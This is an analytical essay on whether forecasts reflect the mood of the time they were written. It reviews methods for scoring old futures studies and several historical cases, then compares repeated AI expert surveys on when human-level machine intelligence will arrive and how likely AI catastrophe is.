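Most old studies use "likely" or "may" where a modern forecaster would give a probability. Mullins and her team assigned these words fixed ranges. They took "will", "should", "likely" and "probably" to mean a chance above 60%, and scored statements with those words as predictions that the event would happen. They took "may" and "could" to mean 40–60%, and excluded those statements. This method is easy to apply consistently, but it treats a cautious "likely" and a flat "will" as the same forecast.

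An alternative is to ask readers what probability they think the wording implies. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues developed this method in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012), and *Analysis reports vs. prediction market* (2018) used it to compare experts' written reports with a market in which people bet on the same events. Muehlhauser wants to see more validation before he relies on it.

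The scorer should assign a range of probabilities to each word such as "likely" and calculate the result at both ends. Suppose a study calls ten good outcomes likely and seven of them happen. If "likely" means 60%, the average signed error is 60 − 70 = −10 points, and the forecasts were too pessimistic. If it means 90%, the error is 90 − 70 = +20 points, and they were too optimistic. Nobody can tell from this study alone whether its forecasts were too pessimistic or too optimistic.

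Assigning the wrong probability to a word like "likely" matters less when comparing studies than when scoring one alone. If authors in cheerful and gloomy years meant the same thing by the word, the mistake shifts both groups' errors in the same direction, and much of the difference between them remains. But cheerful authors might write "will" where gloomy ones would write "may". If the dictionary used to convert words to probabilities leaves out "may", the comparison loses some of the evidence about mood.

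### Comparing with a simpler method

A study that gets 60% of its claims right has done badly if a simple extrapolation would have got 80% right. The scorer therefore needs a baseline forecast for the same claims. Muehlhauser suggests extending the previous trend in a straight line, or using a poll of educated people from the time of the study. The trend line should use only figures that were available when the study was written, since later revisions would give it an unfair advantage.

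Mullins compared the forecasts in her documents with random guesses. Her rule allows an error of 30% of the forecast's length in either direction, which gives a forecast of t years a window of 1 + 0.6t years. The window is 7 years for a ten-year forecast and 19 for a thirty-year one. She assumed the event was equally likely to fall in any of 59 years, so a random guess would succeed with probability 7/59 (12%) for the ten-year forecast and 19/59 (32%) for the thirty-year one. The average over forecasts of 1 to 36 years is about 21%. It falls to 8% with a tolerance of 10% and rises to 60% with a tolerance of 100%.

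Muehlhauser does not find this baseline convincing. One weakness is that it assumes every event happens within the 59 years, when many forecast events never happen. It also treats forecasting continued growth in the world's population as no easier than forecasting a new machine.

A study should get credit for skill only when the evidence shows that it did better than the baseline. Mullins reports that every method in her sample beat guessing, but expert-opinion forecasts succeeded 17% of the time, less often than the guess. Her test could only have shown that a method was worse than a guess, and with 58 forecasts, it failed to show that.

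### Scenarios that carry no probabilities

A scorer can check whether the outcome fell inside the range of the scenarios, which scenario came closest, and whether the authors favoured that one. Suppose a 1980 study gave three scenarios for average yearly growth to 2000, at 1%, 2.5% and 4%, and its authors considered the middle one most plausible. If growth turned out to be 3.5%, the outcome was inside the range, the high scenario came closest, and the authors' favourite had a signed error of −1 percentage point.

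An outcome that falls inside a study's range means little if the range was very wide. If growth over every earlier twenty-year period had been between 1.5% and 3.5%, a range from 1% to 4% was nearly certain to include the result. The scorer can check whether the study's range was narrower than the spread of those earlier periods and still contained the outcome. A study's favourite scenario can also come closest by luck. With four scenarios, one picked at random would do so a quarter of the time.

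Authors often don't say which scenario they think is most likely. Readers who don't know the outcome can try to infer it from which scenario gets the most space, which has a label such as "business as usual", and which one the recommendations assume. If these readers can't agree, the midpoint of the range can serve as the central forecast. The whole range may sit higher in confident years than in gloomy ones, and the midpoint will reflect that even when every study calls its scenarios equally plausible.

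The method used to write scenarios can also affect their range. According to the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of research on scenarios, most practitioners pick the two driving forces they consider most important and most uncertain, and build their scenarios around them. A scorer can check this choice by asking whether those two forces turned out to matter most. The review also cites an argument that this method tends to rule out surprising developments as inconsistent. If the actual outcome fell outside the range, the reason may therefore be the method more than the mood when the scenarios were written.

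### The objection that scenarios are not predictions

Many scenario writers would reject scoring scenarios against what happened. The European Environment Agency states that scenarios are meant to show what might happen, not what will. Cascio tells his audiences that the goal is to be "usefully wrong", since a mistaken scenario can still help readers notice something new. Hendry and Pretis (2023), in *Analysing differences between scenarios*, add that a scenario describes only what should follow if certain assumptions hold.

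A single scenario describes a possibility, so it shouldn't be scored as a forecast. A worst case isn't a mistake just because it never happened. But planners use a set of scenarios to decide which possibilities to prepare for, and they will neglect the others. If the outcome lies far outside the set, the study has misled them even though it predicted nothing.

People who write scenarios also make forecasts. Wicke and colleagues asked their 40 students only for scenarios, yet 35 of them made forecasts, and their first scenarios alone contained 176. Many were hedged with words such as "might", so the scorer still has to treat them with care.

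Conditional claims need separate treatment. In 2020, a scenario suggested that half a million people in the United Kingdom might die of COVID-19 under the policy of the time. The government changed its policy and deaths were lower. Hendry and Pretis use this example to show how a scenario can alter the outcome. It would be wrong to score the scenario as too pessimistic, because it assumed the policy would stay the same. The scorer should set such claims aside or, if some country kept the old policy, check only the link between that policy and deaths there.

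Leaving these cases in could bias a test for mood. Warnings are more likely than reassurances to provoke a response, and forecasters may issue more warnings in gloomy years. Studies from those years would then look too pessimistic partly because people acted on them.

### Testing for mood

Once each study has a signed error, the scorer can compare that error with sentiment when the study was written. Independent measures of sentiment include consumer confidence surveys, polls that ask whether the country is on the right track, and the tone of news reports.

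A study can be written well before it is published. *The Year 2000* drew together five years of work at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, so the scorer should average sentiment over those years instead of using only 1967, the year it was published. A measure of sentiment in the authors' own profession would be better where one exists, because consumer confidence may not reflect a panic among engineers.

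The test is then a regression, a line fitted through many studies:

signed error = a + b × sentiment at the time of writing + noise

The constant a measures optimism or pessimism that doesn't depend on the mood, and the slope b measures how much more optimistic the errors become as the mood improves. Sentiment projection would produce a positive b.

The following figures are invented. On average, studies written in confident years forecast good outcomes for 70% of the things they cover, and studies written in gloomy years for 45%. Sentiment is 1 in a confident year and 0 in a gloomy one, so b is the confident group's error minus the gloomy group's. The table shows four ways things could turn out.

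| Good outcomes that occur (confident / gloomy years) | Signed error in points (confident / gloomy years) | b | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% / 55% | +15 / −10 | 25 | Mood misled the authors |
| 70% / 45% | 0 / 0 | 0 | Mood tracked real information |
| 60% / 50% | +10 / −5 | 15 | Some of each |
| 60% / 35% | +10 / +10 | 0 | Lasting optimism, whatever the mood |

In each row, b equals the gap between the two groups' forecasts (25 points) minus the gap between their outcomes. In the third row, the outcomes differ by 10 points, so 10 of the 25 points reflected real differences in prospects and the other 15 did not.

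Extrapolation could also produce a positive slope, so the scorer should calculate the same errors for the "trend continues" baseline. Suppose that in the first row the baseline forecasts good outcomes 68% of the time in confident years and 47% in gloomy ones. Its errors are +13 and −8, a gap of 21 points. The authors' gap was 25 points, which leaves only 4 points that mood might explain beyond extrapolation.

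### How much evidence a sample really contains

Hundreds of claims may give a scorer much less evidence about mood than the same number of independent claims would, because all the claims in one study share the same authors and the same moment. Mullins's 435 verified forecasts came from 16 documents, an average of about 27 each. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent claims divides the number of claims by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of claims per document and r is the correlation between errors in the same document. If r is 0.2, the 435 forecasts carry about as much information as 70 independent ones. The true figure would be lower still, because one document supplied 76 forecasts and another only one.

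The number of studies matters more. Suppose the average errors of studies typically differ by 20 points for reasons unrelated to mood. With four studies from confident years and four from gloomy ones, the difference between the groups has a standard error (a measure of how far chance typically moves it) of about 14 points, so a gap of 25 points would be suggestive at best. With twenty studies in each group, the standard error falls to about 6 points, and the same gap would be hard to explain by chance.

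That calculation assumes the studies are independent, but studies from the same few years are not. Nine of Mullins's 16 documents appeared between 1972 and 1980, and many of their forecasts were for 2000. Their authors lived through the same oil shocks, and one unexpected development in the 1990s could have made all the forecasts for 2000 wrong in the same direction. A convincing test would need studies from several periods of confidence and gloom, with forecasts due in different decades.

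## What has re-examining old studies of the future found?

Several researchers have checked old studies of the future against what happened. Most worked without fixed scoring rules, and none compared the errors with a separate measure of mood. Some concluded that the fears or hopes of the day misled the forecasters. Others found gloomy forecasts made in prosperous years that seem to have been right.

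### The Dutch survey of 1977

In 1972, the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy began its survey of the year 2000, and *The Limits to Growth* was published. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had written the book for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems. The team's computer model showed economic growth stopping if policies stayed the same. The book was well received in the Netherlands.

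The council asked specialists for background studies on about 18 subjects, from energy to leisure. It planned to describe a single future in which existing developments continued without surprises. After economic growth stalled, the council added the zero-growth variant (B) to the one with continued growth (A). It intended them as the lower and upper limits of what was plausible. Van der Duin and colleagues see the influence of the Club of Rome in variant B.

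A check of the background studies 25 years later found that economic growth had been closer to variant A. If we take the midpoint between the variants as the council's central forecast, the survey was too pessimistic about growth. It also erred on the pessimistic side by overestimating the oil price. The Netherlands used less energy than the studies forecast, and its population in 2000 was about 10% larger than expected.

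Forecasts of travel varied in accuracy. Variant B wrongly assumed that car ownership in 2000 would be the same as in 1972. Variant A overestimated car use and underestimated public transport use, but was right about walking, cycling and mopeds.

These errors are not independent. A forecast that underestimates population will tend to underestimate travel, energy use and pollution too. Variant A overestimated total travel despite underestimating the number of travellers by a tenth, so it overestimated travel per person by an even larger percentage. Scoring population, travel and energy as three separate misses would count one mistake several times.

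The zero-growth variant is the best candidate for sentiment projection, but the council added it when growth really had stalled, so a forecaster unaffected by the mood would also have lowered the bottom of the range. The variant was a mistake only if the council took it more seriously than the slump justified, and we can't tell whether it did because it gave no probabilities.

How well the survey seems to have done on oil also depends on when one checks. Oil prices more than doubled between 1978 and 1980, then collapsed in 1986. Someone reviewing the survey in 1981 might have praised the council's foresight.

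Van der Duin and colleagues looked for successes as well as failures. For example, they credit the survey with putting climate change on the Dutch agenda, and that worrying theme proved important. But they set no scoring rules and gave few figures for the size of the errors. Two of the four researchers also worked for the council whose survey they were judging.

Their account shows how hard it is to say what the mood of 1977 was. They describe a period of enthusiasm and pretension, when people believed social science could help governments plan for the distant future. The same people were also frightened of the oil cartel, so a single scale from gloomy to hopeful would miss part of their mood.

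### Collections of failures

EUISS instead gathered predictions that had not come true and traced the failures to six causes: assuming tomorrow will be like today, extending trends in a straight line, assuming new things must replace old ones, emotion, missing knowledge, and policies that changed in response to a warning. It left out major events that forecasters had missed altogether, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

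Its best example of a passing mood is the 2012 report for the European Union, written soon after the Arab Spring. Besides expecting conditions to favour democracy, the report called cyberspace "largely and increasingly an area of freedom of expression". EUISS thinks the authors had overestimated what social media did to start the uprisings. This explanation is more convincing than a general appeal to the spirit of the age because it connects a particular event to a particular claim. However, the report looked ahead to 2030 and the review appeared in 2019, with 11 of the 18 years still to run. (EUISS had itself published the 2012 report, so it was at least not sparing its own work.)

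A collection of failures can't show whether hopeful or gloomy forecasts do better. Suppose futurists made 100 hopeful forecasts, of which 30 failed, and 100 gloomy ones, of which 60 failed. A reviewer who picks ten striking failures of each kind may conclude that tone makes no difference, even though the hopeful forecasts were much more accurate. The reviewer could also pick ten of each if the figures were reversed.

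Some of the forecasts that EUISS counts as failures have not been tested by events. It includes the idea that a nuclear war would wipe out humanity, and argues from current science that parts of the planet would remain habitable. That argument may be right, but no such war has happened. The review also makes careless errors, calling the biologist Paul Ehrlich "Ehrlicher" and dating his book *The Population Bomb* to 1970 instead of 1968.

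Other writers have used collections of this kind to argue that pessimists are usually wrong. London (1999), in *The end of the world is not nigh*, collects futurists' "howlers" from two centuries and concludes that history has refuted the pessimists. He published it as American investors' confidence was approaching the peak that Greenwood and Shleifer found in January 2000. He may still be right, but his conclusion would be more convincing if someone writing in a less optimistic year had also reached it.

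The World Economic Forum's *How fear for the future can help build a better one* (2025) makes a similar argument using a few famous authors as examples. It notes that antibiotics, television, jazz and votes for women came after Oswald Spengler's thesis that the West was in decline. A pessimist could make an equally long list from the two decades after Spengler's book, including the Great Depression, fascism and a second world war. Neither list would test Spengler's thesis, because neither is based on what he said would happen and by when.

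EUISS describes two cases in which experts did not share the press's alarm. In the 1970s, American magazines warned of a new ice age after a dip in recorded temperatures, although there was already a consensus among scientists that the Earth was warming. During the 2009 swine flu outbreak, the media played up the worst scenarios while the World Health Organization knew that the strain might prove fairly mild. In both cases the experts had measurements that the press ignored. So even an easily identified public mood may not have influenced the people whose forecasts matter.

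### The Global Trends reports

The US National Intelligence Council, which advises the heads of American intelligence, has published reports since 1997 on how the world might look 15 to 20 years later. In *Foreign Policy* magazine in 2012, the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the psychologist Philip Tetlock argued that these reports tended to treat present conventional wisdom as a guide to the distant future.

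This criticism applies to the reports' successes as well as their failures. Horowitz and Tetlock pointed out that some of what the early reports got right, such as the further integration of Western Europe, was already happening in 1997. Much of the present continues, so authors who describe today's concerns as tomorrow's will often be right. But this shows no skill, because a baseline forecast that the trend continues would have been right too. Horowitz and Tetlock wanted the council to attach probabilities to its judgements.

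The report published in 2000 shows how hard it is to score such documents when they give no probabilities. It said Russia was "internally weak" and connected to the international system mainly through its permanent seat on the UN Security Council. EUISS considers that Russia's later actions in Ukraine and the Middle East disproved this, but it also says the Russian economy has underperformed, so the claim about internal weakness may have been partly right. A scorer following Mullins's rules would have split the sentence into two claims.

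Mood may have had nothing to do with the mistake. Russia's economy had shrunk for much of the 1990s and its government had defaulted on its debts in 1998, so anyone who extrapolated from that decade would have expected more decline. EUISS also blames too much attention to the economy and the American government's loss of Russia specialists after the Cold War. The forecast is even hard to classify as gloomy or hopeful, since a weaker Russia was bad news in Moscow but not necessarily in Washington.

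### *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* is probably the most famous gloomy study of the future, and critics often cite it as a failure. EUISS quotes the book as saying that population and industrial capacity would probably collapse "sometime before the year 2010". That date seems inconsistent with the previous sentence in the same quotation, which puts the limits to growth within the next hundred years, or by about 2072. The 1972 book's conclusion about a sudden decline includes no such date.

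Whether the forecast in *The Limits to Growth* has failed depends on the date it gave for collapse. If that date was 2010, the forecast was plainly wrong, but if it allowed a century, nearly half of that time remains. Its model, World3, linked population, food, industrial output, pollution and natural resources. In the "standard run", which assumed no major change in policy, growth continued past the year 2000 and collapse came in the 21st century.

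Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, compared the scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 in *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality* (2008). He found that the data matched the main features of the standard run but did not fit well with scenarios in which people made comprehensive use of new technology or stabilised population and output. EUISS cites Turner's article beside its criticism of the model but doesn't mention this result.

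Gaya Herrington updated the comparison in 2021 with newer data and four scenarios. The standard run was no longer one of the two that fitted best. Of those two, one ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and the other, which assumes rapid technical progress, has declines but no collapse. In both, growth in industrial output, food and welfare stops within about a decade of her study. The scenario in which humanity deliberately stabilises fitted worst.

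Turner and Herrington compared the model with measured data, scenario by scenario, which is a better method than quoting a few alarming sentences. But most of the data come from years when the model also shows growth. A forecaster who said in 1972 that population and output would keep rising would also have been right about those years. The pessimistic and optimistic forecasts differ only in the later part of the curves, and Herrington found that the differences were often still small. Neither comparison could confirm a collapse, because the model places it after the period the data cover.

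The authors wrote the book at the end of a long boom, which counts against the view that gloomy studies simply reflect gloomy economies. *Political Economy at the Millennium* observes that the energy crisis of 1973, a year after publication, led many people to conclude that the world had run into its limits. The crisis therefore explains part of the book's reception, but it came too late to affect the contents. Public concern about pollution had been growing since the 1960s and may have influenced the authors, but they were also reacting to real pollution.

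The book also influenced later studies. The Dutch council read it, and some of the council's pessimism about growth came from it, so the two are not fully independent examples of the pessimism of the 1970s.

### Ten countries in 1967

The best evidence in favour of the pessimists comes from a survey that the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung helped to lead. Starting in 1967, researchers asked roughly 9,000 people in ten countries what they expected the world to be like in 2000. People in richer countries were more pessimistic. In 1984, and again in 2003 in *What Did People Predict for the Year 2000 and What Happened?*, Galtung compared the answers with what had happened since, and both times he judged that the pessimists had been largely right.

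If Galtung is correct, this is a serious problem for the view that forecasts just repeat the mood of their time. In 1967, incomes in Western Europe were rising quickly and unemployment was low by later standards, so people who simply projected their own circumstances forward should have been optimistic. But people in the most comfortable countries expected trouble, which Galtung says did occur.

His results also count against the common advice to discount gloomy forecasts. An official who read the survey in 1967 and adjusted its forecasts to be more optimistic would have made them less accurate.

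The 1984 verdict has weaknesses of its own. It was an interim judgement, made 17 years into the 33 that the survey covered. Galtung also wrote it at a tense moment in the Cold War. NATO had begun to deploy new nuclear missiles in Western Europe at the end of 1983, and the Soviet Union had walked out of arms talks in response. Mass unemployment had returned to much of the continent. In 1984, five years before the Berlin Wall fell, a newspaper reader could easily have thought that the pessimists of 1967 had understood the world better than the optimists.

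Galtung's second verdict partly answers this objection. By 2003 the Cold War had been over for more than a decade and the year 2000 had passed. If the tension of 1984 had produced his first verdict, we would expect him to have softened it by then. He did not, which is some evidence that the verdict did not depend on the moment. The evidence would be stronger if a different person had reached the second verdict, since someone who has published a conclusion has reasons to keep it. The world was also not especially calm in 2003, after the attacks of September 2001 and with a war in Iraq.

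His verdict may also depend on which outcomes he weighed. Between 1967 and 2000, people in rich countries came to live longer and earn more, but most of those countries also saw more divorce and recorded crime. A judge who cares most about income will find the pessimists wrong, while one who cares most about social ties may find them right.

The survey also allows a test that the other studies here do not, because the researchers put the same questions to people in ten countries over roughly the same period. World events were much the same for everyone, but national moods differed. With separate figures for each country's mood at the time, someone could check whether people in more cheerful countries made more hopeful errors about their own country's future. Ten countries is a small number, and richer countries differ from poorer ones in many ways besides mood. Still, this would separate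 mood from world news better than comparing one decade with another.

In the Dutch re-examination, van der Duin and colleagues also draw on Galtung's work when they suggest giving surveys of the future to people on the margins, who don't identify with any particular interest. Such people might be less attached to the dominant ideas of the day. But Galtung's pessimists were ordinary residents of prosperous countries, not outsiders.

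### Hopeful forecasts from confident years

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright assessed the list in 2002 with a panel of judges. Fewer than half of the innovations had arrived in time, but about 80% of those in computers and communications had.

That looks like the counterpart of the Dutch survey, with technical optimism in a confident decade leading to forecasts that were too hopeful. Open Philanthropy gives reasons for caution. Nobody asked a panel of experts in 1967 to rate the same 100 items, so we can't tell how surprising or obvious each one seemed at the time. Many items were vague enough to give the judges trouble. It's also unclear how far Kahn and Wiener meant the list as a forecast. They wrote that for each innovation "a responsible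 opinion can be found" that it was very likely before 2000, which is a weaker claim than calling it very likely themselves.

General enthusiasm for technology should have inflated the forecasts in every field by a similar amount, so mood alone would not explain why 80% succeeded in computing and fewer than half did in the other fields. The forecasters either knew more about computing or were lucky that progress there was so fast.

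Americans' optimism also varied widely between subjects in a 1998 survey that Gallup has since revisited. The survey was taken in the middle of a boom and covered expectations for life in 2025. Just over half of respondents (53%) thought the average American's quality of life would be better, and 42% thought it would be worse. While 69% expected the lives of the rich to improve, only 43% expected this for the middle class and 35% for the poor. Respondents were optimistic about medicine and technology but pessimistic about crime, terrorism, the environment and world peace.

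Neither extrapolation nor the good economy easily explains their pessimism about crime. Violent crime in the United States had been falling for several years by 1998 and is now well below its 1998 level, so people who extended the trend would have been right. Perhaps they were remembering the high crime of the early 1990s or watching a lot of crime on television, but we can't tell from the poll.

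Axios' *Prognosticating in 1999* (2026) reports that 78% of respondents to a Pew Research Center poll, taken about a year after Gallup's, expected the environment to improve by 2050. Gallup's respondents had been gloomy about environmental harm. The national mood can hardly have changed that much in a year, so the wording of the questions or the longer horizon probably explains more of the difference. Anyone who compared the two polls without accounting for the wording and horizon might mistake their effects for a surge of optimism.

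Axios also says that the public's forecast about space travel "didn't quite pan out". In 1999, 57% of respondents thought that ordinary people would be in space by 2050, so the forecast has 24 years left to run. Other re-examinations also judge forecasts before their deadlines. This can bias the verdict against both hopeful and gloomy forecasts, because a forecast that something will happen looks like a failure until it does, even if it happens in time.

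### Seventy years of pessimism

A much broader claim about tone has circulated among people who write about foresight for the European Union. It appears in the introduction to a 2019 report on global trends to 2030 from the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), through which EU institutions study long-term trends together. The report says one study found that pessimism is the common feature of "all studies undertaken on the future over the last 70 years". It adds that pessimism does not improve accuracy, "as one study shows".

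The footnote to the claim about 70 years lists three works instead of one study:

| Work cited | What it is | Could it show 70 years of pessimism up to 2019? |
|---|---|---|
| Bernard Cazes, *Histoire des futurs* (1986) | A history of ideas about the future since Saint Augustine | No, it stops 33 years too early |
| David Hecht, *The Neural Basis of Optimism and Pessimism* (2013) | A review article in a neurobiology journal | No, its subject is the brain |
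| Bruno Tertrais, *L'apocalypse n'est pas pour demain* (2011) | A book against "catastrophism", as its subtitle puts it | Only up to 2011, and it argues a case |

The 70 years might have been counted back from 2011 or from 1986 and then repeated in 2019 without adjustment. Counting back from 1986 would start the period in 1916. Tertrais seems the likelier source on dates alone, but a book written to refute prophets of doom is likely to discuss them more than the optimists. None of the three titles suggests that anyone took a systematic sample of futures studies and measured the tone of each.

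Florence Gaub's review for EUISS uses Cazes's book for a different purpose, citing five pages of it to show that too much optimism and too much pessimism have both led forecasters astray. If past forecasters were sometimes too optimistic, then studies of the future were not all pessimistic in tone.

The 2019 report's claim that studies of the future are all pessimistic is wrong, because several were hopeful. Kahn and Wiener's list is one example. EUISS gives others, including a 2005 British Telecom timeline that predicted extinct species would return by 2010 and artificial intelligences would sit in parliament by 2015. EUISS also considered the EU's own 2012 report full of wishful thinking. The 2019 report is itself an exception, since its authors say they wrote it "in the spirit of constructive optimism".

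The weaker claim that most such studies are pessimistic may still be true. The European Commission page gives as a reason that negative statements get more attention. But that also suggests that gloomy studies are more likely to be remembered and reprinted, so a historian who relied on the studies people still talk about would overestimate how pessimistic futurists' studies were as a whole.

The footnote to the claim that "pessimism brings no accuracy" leads back to Gaub's review of failed predictions, which can't support the claim because it contains no successes. Mullins's verified forecasts would allow a comparison if someone labeled each one hopeful or gloomy. Until then, both the claim and the opposite view, which Galtung's survey encourages, are guesses.

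If futures studies really had been pessimistic for 70 years, that would be evidence against sentiment projection. Those decades included the long post-war boom, the oil shocks, the end of the Cold War and the 2008 financial crisis, so a tone that stayed the same throughout can't have followed the mood. Something lasting about the people who write or pay for such studies would be a better explanation. Ipsos' *Portrait of A Futurist* hints at what that might be. It found futurists happier and more optimistic than the general public about most things, but more pessimistic about the future of the world as a whole. One survey can't show that this attitude has lasted for decades, but it does suggest that a futurist's general cheerfulness and view of the world need to be measured separately.

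### Tone, mood and themes

The table below compares the tone of five of these forecasts with the state of the economy when people made them.

| Forecast | Economy at the time | Tone | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's list, 1967 | Strong growth | Hopeful about technology | Fewer than half came true in time |
| Galtung's richer countries, from 1967 | Strong growth | Gloomy | Largely right, according to Galtung |
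| *The Limits to Growth*, 1972 | Strong growth | Gloomy | Not yet due |
| Dutch survey, 1977 | Growth had stalled | Partly gloomy | Too gloomy about growth and oil |
| EU report, 2012 | Euro crisis | Hopeful about democracy and rights | Too hopeful by 2019 |

The tone matches the state of the economy in only two cases, Kahn and Wiener's list and the Dutch survey. The others can be matched to a different mood, such as environmental alarm for 1972 or the Arab Spring for 2012, because someone who already knows a study's tone can nearly always find something in the news to fit it. None of the re-examinations avoided this problem by choosing a measure of mood beforehand, and few counted successes as carefully as failures. Five well-known forecasts are also far too few to estimate how strongly mood affects errors.

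Events seem to change how people generally picture the future. Time's *Can The Millennium Deliver?* describes how the First World War, with its deadly machines, darkened visions of the future. Some visions were dark before the war too, such as a 1903 novel by William Wallace Cook in which robots called "muglugs" take workers' jobs and companies sell people air and sunshine. The war was also evidence of what machines could do, so writers who became gloomier after 1918 may have been learning from it.

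The case that a study's themes reflect its time is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on whether the forecasts came true. Van der Duin and colleagues noticed that the Dutch council had commissioned studies of public participation and social services, which were widely discussed in the 1970s, but none devoted to technology, migration or security. They also found a succession of fashionable ideas in later work, from "post-industrial society" in the 1970s to free-market thinking in the 1990s and the "knowledge society" after 2000. Even a study whose forecasts all come true can leave its readers unprepared if it covers only the topics of its own day.

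People who re-examine old studies are also influenced by the mood of their own time. Migration and security dominated Dutch politics in the early 2000s, when van der Duin and his colleagues listed what the council had left out.

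## Have AI experts' answers moved with the mood?

Researchers have asked similar groups of AI experts nearly the same questions in different years, which avoids one weakness of the old studies of the future. We can therefore compare the answers with events that made people more hopeful or more afraid. Nobody yet knows the outcome on the gravest questions, so these surveys mainly help with the first part of the test, whether forecasts move with the mood.

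The longest series of surveys comes from the research group AI Impacts, which questioned researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Almost all the 2023 questions were identical to the earlier ones, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Grace, Stewart and colleagues published the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The group collected the 2024 answers in December of that year but released them only in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2019 and published it in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

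The Forecasting Research Institute has questioned superforecasters as well as experts in two other projects. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the first, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which the institute brought 169 people together between June and October 2022 and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. In its current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute has questioned a standing panel in waves since the summer of 2025. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents the ninth wave, which covered catastrophe.

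### The answers since 2012

The arrival dates below are the years by which respondents as a group saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts defines HLMI as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

The harm questions come in three forms:

- **Extremely bad outcome:** respondents assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. The worst is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".
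- **Extinction or disempowerment:** respondents give the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. There is no deadline.
- **Catastrophe by 2100:** respondents give the probability that AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

| When asked | Survey and respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | Harm question | Median (mean, where available) |
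|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom, 170 | 2040 | Extremely bad outcome | (18%) |
| 2016 | AI Impacts, 352 | 2061 | Extremely bad outcome | 5% |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues, 296 | 2060 | Extremely bad outcome | 2% |
| Summer 2022 | AI Impacts, 738 | 2060 | Extremely bad outcome | 5% |
| | | | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% |
| June–October 2022 | XPT, 169 | – | Catastrophe by 2100 | AI experts 12%, superforecasters 2.1% |
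| Autumn 2023 | AI Impacts, 2,778 | 2047 | Extremely bad outcome | 5% |
| | | | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% (16.2%) |
| December 2024 | AI Impacts, 1,580 | 2042 | Extinction or disempowerment | 10% (18.3%) |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP, ninth wave | – | Catastrophe by 2100 | Experts 5%, superforecasters 2.4% |

Many respondents saw only some of the questions. In the 2023 survey, for instance, 1,321 people answered this version of the extinction question.

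Some of the differences come from who was surveyed and what they were asked, rather than when. Müller and Bostrom's mean of 18% almost matches the 18.3% of December 2024, but many of their respondents had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence. The mean was 24% among those attendees and 8% among the most-cited AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom also asked only about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, which partly explains why their respondents forecast an early date.

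In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked most of their respondents about machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Machines that surpass everyone at everything could do more damage, so a lower estimate makes sense for the 2019 question. The 2% therefore doesn't show that experts were briefly less worried either.

### Alarm in 2023 and calm in 2024

AI Impacts finished its 2022 survey a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By the time it ran the survey again in autumn 2023, two open letters on the dangers of AI had drawn wide attention. One called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and the other compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

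Researchers' median estimates of harm did not rise with that alarm. Both stayed at 5% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues report that this had no notable effect on opinion.

The median for extinction or disempowerment then doubled to 10% in December 2024, after the alarm had faded from the news. According to Insider.gr, people who predicted an AI catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before the summer of 2026, while attention turned to AI's effect on the economy. The median had not changed while public alarm was rising.

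This is evidence against the simplest version of the sentiment claim, in which experts' fears rise and fall with the headlines, but it is weaker evidence against other versions. No one measured researchers' own mood separately, and the mood of 2023 included both excitement and fear, whose effects on the estimates could have cancelled out. Researchers may also have taken a year to absorb the arguments in the open letters. A delayed response to an argument could be reasonable, but if we allow any delay, we can match almost any change to some earlier event.

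The shift in 2024 was also smaller than the doubled median suggests. The mean rose by only 2.1 percentage points, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Medians can jump like this when people answer in round numbers. For example, if 48 of 100 researchers answer 10% or more and the other 52 answer 5% or less, with at least four at exactly 5%, the median is 5%. If four of those at 5% move to 10%, the median becomes 10%, but the mean rises by only 0.2 points.

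Chance could explain part of the rise in the mean. If answers typically differ from the mean by 23 points, and about half of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the question in 2024 saw this one, the difference between the two years' means has a standard error of about one point. A rise of 2.1 points would then be near the upper limit of what chance alone often produces.

Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the median can also stay at 5% while many people on either side of it change their minds, so its long run at 5% is weak evidence that views were stable. The fall in the share answering 10% or more is better evidence that fear did not grow in 2023, because that share can change even when the median does not.

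### Arrival dates moved much more

Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date for HLMI moved just one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved 13 years earlier by 2023 and another five by December 2024.

ChatGPT and GPT-4, the more capable OpenAI model that followed it, gave researchers evidence about what machines could do and also caused a wave of excitement. Both the evidence and the excitement would lead experts to forecast earlier dates, so we can't tell from the direction of the change which mattered more.

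The forecasts for particular tasks offer a partial check. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in both years, such as folding laundry or assembling any LEGO set. If new evidence had shown that machines were improving faster in general, the dates for these tasks should have moved earlier too. They moved one year earlier on average, with earlier dates for 21 tasks and later dates for 11.

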